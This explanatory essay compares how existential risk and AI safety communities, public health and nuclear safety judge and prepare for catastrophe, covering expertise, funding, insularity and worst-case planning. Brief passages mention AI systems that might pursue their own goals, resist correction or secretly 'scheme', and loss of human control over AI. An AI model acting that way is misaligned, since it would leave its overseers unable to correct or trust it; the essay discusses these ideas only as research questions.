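# How existential risk communities, public health and nuclear safety perceive and prepare for catastrophe

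## The communities being compared

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The existential risk communities are the linked researchers, funders, online forums and organisations whose declared aim is to reduce it. They took shape around 2000, and they include much of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Two older fields also prepare for disasters that seldom or never happen. Epidemiologists and public health officials prepare for pandemics, and nuclear specialists try to prevent reactor accidents, the theft of bomb material and nuclear war. People in all these fields must judge dangers with few past cases to go on and decide how much precaution is justified, and they do this in very different ways.

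Leaders in AI safety make this comparison themselves. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called work against AI-caused extinction "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (the two most cited computer scientists), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement lists AI as a priority without giving a probability or a date, whereas the headline of the press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", so a person could sign the statement and still reject the headline. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, one purpose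 was to show how many experts take the gravest risks seriously. The statement is good evidence of that concern but weak evidence of the size of the risk.

An older argument from the same community holds that experience with pandemics and reactor accidents is a poor guide to existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced the term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that societies learned to handle danger by trial and error, from disasters such as Chernobyl, influenza and smallpox. Extinction allows no second attempt. Institutions and attitudes that grew out of other dangers may therefore fail against it, and people must foresee the threat and bear the burden of prevention in advance. The argument is sound for extinction itself but weaker for the events that precede it, because small failures and near misses can recur many times, and reactor engineers have long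 had to design against accidents they had never seen. The older fields may well offer more useful lessons for some tasks than for others.

### Hazard, probability, severity and risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a virus or a reactor core. Probability is the chance that the hazard causes a given harm within a given period. Severity is the size of that harm. Risk combines probability and severity, most simply by multiplying them.

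A hypothetical accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death a year. A hypothetical event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million that would kill all eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths a year. By this measure, extinction can deserve more attention than an accident ten thousand times as likely. The weakness of this method is that it depends on a probability that can't be checked against past human extinctions, because there have been none. If the true chance of extinction is 1 in 10 billion, the expected toll falls below one death a year.

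Bostrom divides severity into scope (how many people the event affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He defines probability as the best current subjective estimate. The first atomic bomb test therefore counts as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not. A reactor engineer relies more on failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, which probabilistic risk assessment combines into an estimate for the whole plant.

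Disaster planners also consider vulnerability. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster risk office, gives the standard equation as hazard times vulnerability equals risk. The same virus kills more people where hospitals are weak and few people are immune, so a health ministry can lower the risk by strengthening hospitals or increasing immunity, even if the virus stays the same.

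Existential risks belong to a wider class, global catastrophic risks. Definitions of this class differ, so a claim that global catastrophe is unprecedented needs to state its threshold. A common threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's population. COVID-19 falls far short, with about 7 million deaths and upper estimates of 20 million. The 1918 influenza also falls far short, even at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, or 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani name only the Black Death and a much-contested prehistoric population crash, linked to the eruption of Mount Toba, as events thought to have met the threshold. An earlier definition required 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, which COVID-19 meets on the upper estimates. Sundaram and Mani call both sets of figures arbitrary.

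### From the atomic scientists to AI safety

In June 1945 scientists in Chicago who had worked on the American atomic bomb helped advance the Franck report, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. The same group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue appeared four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, treat these scientists as founders of the subject and use the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock to chart what followed. The Clock first appeared on the magazine's cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved it to three minutes after the first Soviet test in 1949. It stood at two minutes in 1953, after both powers had exploded hydrogen bombs, at 17 minutes in 1991 and at 90 seconds in early 2023. These times are a metaphor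 for expert judgement, not a measure of probability.

In a 1955 manifesto, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, kept channels of communication open during the Cold War and did background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how a nuclear war could harm people far from any target. Fires in burning cities would lift soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail. The models behind this "nuclear winter" were primitive even for their time, and researchers still dispute how much a limited war would cool the Earth. But the hypothesis influenced Soviet and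 American arms control, and it turned a fear about the end of civilisation into something scientists could calculate and criticise.

Warnings about machines predate nuclear weapons. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces them from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the computing pioneer Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener worried that people might give a machine a purpose that differs from what they really want. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself might do so very quickly and slip out of human control. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to speed up the development of AI, but he came to fear the result and redirected it to focus on the danger. The institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and now campaigns for an international halt to work on AI that would surpass human ability.

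Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk and put nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence into a single category. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the university closed in April 2024 after years of friction with the philosophy faculty. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and it is still running. It launched a master's degree in 2025, with about 30 students from 14 countries in the first class, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026).

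Sundaram and Mani describe a shift in methods from the atomic scientists' simple causal chains, through the philosophers' concern with the value of the whole future, to research on how failures spread through connected systems such as food supply and shipping. The academic field remains small and narrow. A search of the Scopus database for "existential risk" returned 455 documents up to 2024. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the field's publications in Sundaram and Mani's count, and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

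Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, developed alongside this research. So did longtermism, the view that improving the far future deserves great moral weight. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues call the ideas of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk foundational to AI safety. Effective altruism's money and habits have also shaped the field. AI safety now includes government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, teams inside the companies that build AI models, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Specialised organisations had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Those figures probably undercount the work, since many university researchers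 do it without calling it AI safety. Some people in the field study fraud, bias or ordinary reliability rather than extinction.

### Public health and its limited central authority

Epidemiology is the study of how and why disease spreads through populations. Public health preparedness applies that knowledge through surveillance, laboratories, vaccine stocks and emergency plans. National governments hold most of the power, and their health ministries and disease agencies can close schools, restrict travel and buy medicines.

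The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, coordinates them. The International Health Regulations legally require its member states to notify it of any outbreak that may threaten other countries. The WHO's Director-General can then formally declare a public health emergency of international concern. The recommendations that follow are not binding, as Sundaram and Mani point out, and nobody enforces governments' duty to prepare for outbreaks. During COVID-19, most countries acted largely on their own.

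Public health has far more practice dealing with catastrophe than the existential risk communities. Before COVID-19, the WHO had already declared international emergencies over H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika, even though pandemics were not then on the public's radar, as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, remarked in 2023.

Governments have since extended and weakened this system. The World Health Assembly adopted the first Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. Its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines developed by studying them, is unfinished; the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. The United States, the WHO's largest donor, left in January 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*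 that the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to 4.2 billion dollars, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had in early 2025.

### Reactor safety, nuclear security and the avoidance of nuclear war

"Nuclear risk" is a misleading phrase, because separate groups of people manage its parts under separate rules.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities. A utility runs each plant under a licence, and a national regulator sets the requirements, inspects the plant and can order it to shut down. Broken equipment, human error and natural events such as earthquakes and floods can all cause accidents.

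Nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and unauthorised use of nuclear material and weapons. Its tools include guards, vaults and precise records of material. Its planners have to assume an opponent who looks for the weakest point, rather than an accidental failure such as a corroding pipe. Resolution 1540 of the United Nations Security Council requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the further task of inspecting civil nuclear sites to verify that governments are not diverting material to weapons.

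Heads of government, armed forces and diplomats are responsible for avoiding nuclear war. Russia and the United States hold well over 90% of the world's warheads. Sundaram and Mani note that even within NATO, the government that owns a nuclear weapon decides whether to use it. The Security Council enforces the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers. Reactor inspectors have no say in any of this, so a good safety record at power stations is not evidence that war is unlikely.

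### How the hazards differ

The table compares the main hazards. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain or correct what an AI system does.

| Hazard | How often so far | Is the harm reversible? | Is there an adversary? | Who owns the hazard? | Who may order it stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Repeatedly | Deaths are not; societies have recovered | No | Nobody | Each government, on its own territory |
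| Major reactor accident | Rarely: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) | Partly; land can stay contaminated for decades | No | The plant's operator | The national regulator |
| Theft or sabotage of nuclear material | Small thefts; no terrorist nuclear explosion | Guards or police may recover material; an explosion is final | Yes, one that adapts | States and licensed operators | Regulators, police and armed forces |
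| Nuclear war | Two bombs on cities in 1945; no nuclear exchange | Doubtful after a large war | Yes, a rival state | Nine states | Only the governments that hold the weapons |
| Catastrophic loss of control of AI | Never | Possibly not | Disputed | A few companies, and anyone with a copy of a published model | Mainly the developer; government powers are new |

Reactor safety is the simplest case because one operator owns the hazard and one regulator can stop it. A natural pandemic has no owner to license or fine, so governments can act only on its spread. An engineered pandemic would be a separate case, with an adversary and, at least at first, an owner. Rees told Physics Today that others can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, whereas one person in a laboratory can create a pathogen.

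AI is like a reactor in that a company builds the hazard and could switch it off, but as in the arms race, each developer may fear losing ground by stopping first. Publishing a model adds a problem that neither has, because anyone can copy the files and no recall can reach every copy.

The word "disputed" in the table refers to a central disagreement about how advanced AI systems will behave. Some researchers expect these systems to pursue their own goals and resist correction. If they are right, nuclear security is the closer model, because its methods assume an intelligent opponent. Researchers who expect AI to behave more like complicated machinery that sometimes fails will find more to borrow from reactor safety.

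### Where the communities overlap

The fields share people and problems. Stephen Luby, a public-health physician, co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Daniel Holz, a physicist, founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Both that laboratory and the Cambridge centre have epidemiologists on their teams. Sundaram and Mani suggest that global catastrophic biological risks have perhaps the most developed definition of any global catastrophic risk, probably because theory and practice in biosecurity and public health are relatively mature. The definition covers natural, deliberate and accidental releases of biological agents that could lead to a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control.

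This overlap makes the groups' opinions harder to compare. When biosecurity specialists and existential risk researchers agree, it may be partly because some people belong to both groups. The pandemic and nuclear professors who signed the 2023 statement are a poor sample of their colleagues because they chose to sign. The groups' duties are easier to tell apart than their members. For example, a virologist may draft a ministry's influenza plan and also publish on human extinction, but a minister is accountable for the plan.

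## Who counts as an expert

Anyone who wants to run a reactor or lead an outbreak investigation needs an institution's approval. No institution controls entry to AI safety as a whole, and people gain standing in the field by impressing those already in it.

### Training, publication and pay

Epidemiologists usually take a master's degree or doctorate, often after qualifying as doctors, nurses or vets, and then learn by investigating outbreaks. The best-known training programme is the American Epidemic Intelligence Service, which began in 1951 and places its officers in federal, state and local health agencies for two years. Dozens of other countries run similar programmes. Many graduates take government posts, where their advice has official authority.

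Reactor operators face stricter requirements. In the United States, an operator must pass a medical check, a written examination and a practical test under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. The licence lasts six years, requires regular retraining, and expires if the operator leaves the utility. Most engineers who design and analyse plants hold no such licence. The regulator controls their work through their employer, which must submit its safety analysis for review.

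People can work in AI safety without a degree or a licence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing drew many of today's researchers into the field, has no degree. Newcomers often start in a student group or an online forum and then apply for a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs them with established researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

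The forums also screen contributors. LessWrong is a discussion site where many researchers first post their work on alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values. Its moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and votes from members with a better record count for more, as *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes. The more selective AI Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. An unknown writer can rise quickly under this system if existing members judge their argument to be strong.

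| | Public health | Nuclear safety | Existential risk communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | A degree, then field service | Technical training or an engineering degree, then training at a particular plant | Any background, then forums and fellowships |
| Who admits people | Universities and health agencies | Utilities; the regulator licenses operators | Mentors, donors, forum moderators, universities and AI companies |
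| Where findings appear | Journals and official bulletins | Filings to the regulator, and journals | Preprints, forum posts and company reports, with some peer-reviewed papers |
| Who pays | Mainly governments | Mainly utilities | A few large donors, AI companies and some governments |
| Who settles a dispute | Advisory committees, then ministers | The regulator, subject to the courts | Nobody for the field as a whole |

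AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore had to supplement an existing database with papers from 35 organisations and various individual authors. It left out blog posts, although researchers often discuss the latest work in them.

Independent checks also seem rare in AI alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is small enough that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, can reject a utility's safety claims. They require several layers of protection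 and continuous auditing of the assumptions behind a plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe.

Existential risk research depends heavily on a few donors, partly because American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding AI alignment. The best known donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than 205 million dollars since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from the same donor. Donors in this group also pay for fellowships, so they influence who enters the field as well as what it studies.

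### Four channels that sustain AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, colleagues at the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, examined how this system keeps itself going. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In a descriptive study, they traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and analysed four channels through which the ideas develop and spread.

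- **Online community building** covers forums and career advice. The study imagines a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the forums.
- **Forecasting** produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Research papers** turn the general worry into technical problems.
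- **Prize competitions** offer money for work on questions that the organisers choose, which can attract people from outside the field.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that community building and knowledge production reinforce each other. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and carry the community's ideas into wider debate. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped this up by paying for organisations, research and media across the community. The fund closed after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community survived.

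The study gives a convincing account of how AI safety recruits people and spreads its ideas. It does not test whether those ideas are wrong, and it has no comparison group. Schools of public health also attract young people with strong moral convictions and teach them a shared set of methods. AI safety's funding is more unusual, because one small circle of donors can pay for career advice, forecasts, papers and prizes.

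### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is the academic field closest to AI safety. It concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

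Roytburg and Miller labeled papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then drew a network linking co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

The reported share of links joining authors from the same camp was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These percentages are consistent with each other if the count excludes every link to a mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so the result is better evidence of a gap between two groups of specialists than of a whole field split in half.

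Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains, which they treat as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration must come from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. The length of the chains is clearer evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

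By that measure the divide is real but moderate. It could be wider outside these conferences, because the data exclude preprints and forum posts.

The disagreement is partly over priorities. Many ethics researchers object that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Researchers on the engineering side complain that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to translate into changes to a model. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

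### Whose values define existential risk

A narrow group may also define the problem in a way that few others would accept. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. It rests on three beliefs: that the goal is the greatest total well-being, including that of people who might exist in the future (total utilitarianism); that there is value in turning humans into longer-lived, more capable beings (transhumanism); and that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future (strong longtermism).

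These beliefs change what counts as a catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom listed a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as a type of existential risk. By this definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree with this classification.

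Their evidence that such views are rare is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their results. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports a survey of LessWrong members in which 63.9% did. Neither survey covered the whole techno-utopian approach, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the forum's moral views are unusual even among philosophers.

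Most people in the existential risk field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and its wealthy donors often hold advisory positions. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. Senior epidemiologists and nuclear regulators also fit this definition. The criticism is stronger for AI safety because elected officials and courts have less control over what its experts do inside private companies.

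Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. They also want the public to help judge which risks are worth taking. They point to the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommended research into safe general AI rather than a delay or a halt. People with other values might have chosen a delay. This criticism fits the field less well today, because several of its best-known organisations now campaign for a pause. It is also weaker for extinction itself, since Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid it.

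### Insularity and the case for working outside universities

Critics also say that AI safety researchers spend too much time with one another. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company staff in London and the Bay Area who work together, live together and date one another, so that groupthink can pass for truth. It quotes a research team's concerns about studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals. The team warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who expect superhuman AI soon may read too much into a model's odd behaviour. It compares this danger to mistakes researchers made 50 years ago when they tried to show that apes could learn language.

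Insularity can also waste effort. Specialists in language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Many of these newcomers do not engage with mainstream conferences, so they end up reinventing existing methods.

Defenders of the separate system reply that universities neglected the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Donors linked to effective altruism took the risk seriously early and funded work that few others would.

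Outsiders could also work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Overworked peer reviewers in computer science also hand so many papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, condemned the practice in its ethics policy.

Past neglect of the subject explains why a separate system arose, but it is a weaker reason to keep one now that the subject is, as Saphra says, "super, super hot" in universities. Speed matters when researchers find a dangerous behaviour in a new model, but a claim that may shape a law for years can usually wait three months for a sceptical reviewer. Krueger has also heard researchers say they avoid academic venues because everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

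Commercial secrecy makes outside checking even harder. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before publication and commented mostly on how it would look. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

### Capture and deference in the older fields

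Formal credentials do not guarantee independence. Critics have long accused nuclear regulators of capture, meaning that they serve the industry they are supposed to control. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s after critics objected that one agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Japan kept a similar conflict of interest for much longer, with its safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry. In 2012 a commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, all of which employed well-qualified engineers.

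Public health experts depend on governments for information about outbreaks and, if they are official advisers, for their positions. The WHO generally needs a country's consent to investigate an outbreak on its territory. In January 2020 it passed on the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people. In June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

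Biologists have at times written their own rules in a group as narrow as any in AI safety. In 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Their expertise helped them agree on sensible laboratory safeguards, which became the basis for much of the world's regulation. But Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that only one bioethicist attended and that the agenda omitted biological warfare and gene therapy. This choice of agenda kept wider ethical questions out of the discussion.

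Public health and nuclear safety differ from AI safety more in how their experts can be corrected than in how impartial those experts are. Japan's parliament could investigate the country's nuclear regulators, and in 2012 Japan replaced the discredited agency with a separate one. A health minister who ignores good advice can lose office. The existential risk communities have many critics, but none who can make them change course.

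### The split over working inside AI companies

The communities' sharpest internal dispute is about whether safety researchers should help build the technology they fear. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the release of a public statement against the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the Center's statement on extinction three years earlier.

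*The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

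The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition". They include the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group PauseAI, along with Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Tim Colbourn, a professor of global health and epidemiology in London. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

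The usual argument for working inside an AI company is that nobody can stop the race, so careful people should be among the leaders and act more safely than their rivals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the username So8res (2026). He is unsure whether building such a technology can be right in these circumstances, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change them.

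Some insiders have reached a similar view. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation demands. Whether a cautious company at the front of the race reduces the danger depends largely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. It may do so if careful engineering is enough, but if the problem is far harder, it may help bring the danger closer.

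Counting signatures cannot establish who is an expert. Anyone could apply to sign through the website, and many of the most eminent signatories made their names in mathematics, physics or law. Campaigners for a pause and advocates of faster development probably also had different reasons for signing. The organisers had to rely on prestige from other fields because AI safety has no recognised qualification, and they took their case to the public because no regulator could decide it. Nuclear engineers who accused a utility of running an unsafe reactor could take their evidence to an authority with the power to shut the reactor down.

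## Which worst cases each field plans for

Before a regulator can call a reactor safe, it has to decide which accidents the reactor must survive. No plant could withstand every conceivable event, and no health ministry could stock medicines for every possible germ, so planners need a rule for which events are severe and credible enough to prepare for. Nuclear engineers work mainly from a list of causes, such as a broken pipe or an earthquake. Public health planners usually start from diseases they have already seen. Scholars of existential risk start from an outcome, such as human extinction, and work back to its possible causes.

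### Design-basis accidents and defence in depth

A design-basis accident is one that a nuclear plant must withstand without harm to the public. Designers choose a set of these accidents, such as the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, and show that the plant's safety systems would cope with each one. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, an American government report introduced the idea of design-basis accidents in 1973, together with defence in depth. Defence in depth means building several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails, the next can still stop the accident.

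The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recognises five levels. The last column of the table shows what happened to each during the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

| Level | Purpose | At Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through sound design and construction | The flood disabled equipment |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to a safe state | The flood disabled equipment |
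| 3 | Control design-basis accidents with safety systems | The flood disabled equipment, and cooling failed |
| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse | Operators lacked power, working instruments and adequate procedures |
| 5 | Protect people through emergency response | More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes |

A list of design-basis accidents omits any that engineers judge too unlikely. In 1975 a second American study drew attention to these rarer accidents, and the IAEA later added them to its design standards. *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) explains the changes, which date from 2012 and 2016. Designers must now also consider "design extension conditions", which are accidents more severe than the design basis or involving additional failures. The standard for these is less strict: a design-basis accident should not force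 anyone outside the site to take protective action, but a design extension condition may require measures that are limited in area and duration, provided there is time to carry them out.

The IAEA asks for "practical elimination" of the worst outcomes, which means designers must show that a large or early release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. A release is large if limited off-site measures could not protect people, and early if those measures would probably come too late to be fully effective. Engineers start from an outcome and search for every sequence of events that could lead to it, much as existential risk scholars do. However, IAEA standards do not bind governments, and the agency's guide on practical elimination applies mainly to new plants.

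Nuclear security has a separate list, the "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from insiders. Nuclear war has no agreed equivalent, because each government chooses its own planning scenarios and keeps most of them secret.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's coast sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The original 1966 design allowed for a tsunami of 3 metres, and a reassessment using a 2002 method raised this to 5.7 metres (Omoto, *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, 2016). The water rose to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level, while the ground around the damaged reactors stood at about 10 metres.

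The planners of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had relied mainly on historical records, which showed frequent earthquakes of around magnitude 8 in the area. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible. Yet places with similar geology had produced earthquakes that large within the previous few decades, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

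The Fukushima Daiichi plant had generous safety margins against shaking but no comparable margin against flooding. The IAEA found no sign that the earthquake damaged the plant's main safety features. *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks* describes a "cliff edge", a point at which slightly worse conditions cause vastly more damage. Once the water rose above the ground level of the turbine hall, it poured inside. Most of the electrical supply failed, and the fuel melted in three reactors. One flood could defeat several layers of protection because they shared a weakness.

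Planners had also left out the failure of several reactors at once and a prolonged loss of all electrical power. They could have prepared for both without predicting the height of the tsunami or knowing that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible. For example, they could have asked what would happen if all cooling power failed, whatever the cause.

The Fukushima accident shows the harm done by slow revision as well as by a narrow list of worst cases. Before the accident, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, ran a trial calculation with a newer model of possible earthquakes and got flood levels similar to those of 2011. The company was still studying the matter when the tsunami came and had added no protection in response to the result. Japanese rules did not require plants to reassess such hazards regularly.

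### What biological experts regard as the worst case

Public health planners also rely heavily on past events. Many national pandemic plans before 2020 centred on influenza, but the pandemic that year was caused by a coronavirus. In 2018, the WHO had tried to allow for surprises by adding "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities.

*Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) draws on telephone interviews with 44 experts, conducted over six months in 2017, about what they thought the very worst biological events would be. The team, based at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted to help advocates win support for preparedness. The experts came from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, and their fields included the life sciences, the history of plagues, disaster medicine, security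 policy and existential risk.

Interviewers described a global catastrophic risk as a situation that could affect the whole human species or radically change the course of civilisation. They asked what biological event would qualify, how people might prevent or contain it, and how to talk about it persuasively. The description mentioned only an outcome, but most interviewees answered with a familiar cause, such as the 1918 influenza or the Black Death. Many thought influenza was the most likely cause because it mutates regularly and spreads fast.

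Interviewees who named engineered pathogens thought these were more likely than natural ones to do permanent damage. They pointed out that humanity had recovered from every natural pandemic. Some added that a very lethal natural pathogen tends to kill people before they can pass it on. By contrast, almost no one would be immune to a synthesised smallpox virus. The interviewees did not clearly agree on whether an accident or an attack was the more likely source.

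The experts also disagreed about what counts as an existential event. One set the threshold at five billion deaths. Others included malaria, dengue and HIV, which kill millions of people but not all at once. Others included crop diseases that could cause famine, and one historian cited syphilis in Hawai'i, which reduced fertility for generations. The right preparations depend on the definition. Vaccine production is urgent for a fast new virus, while food reserves matter more for a crop disease.

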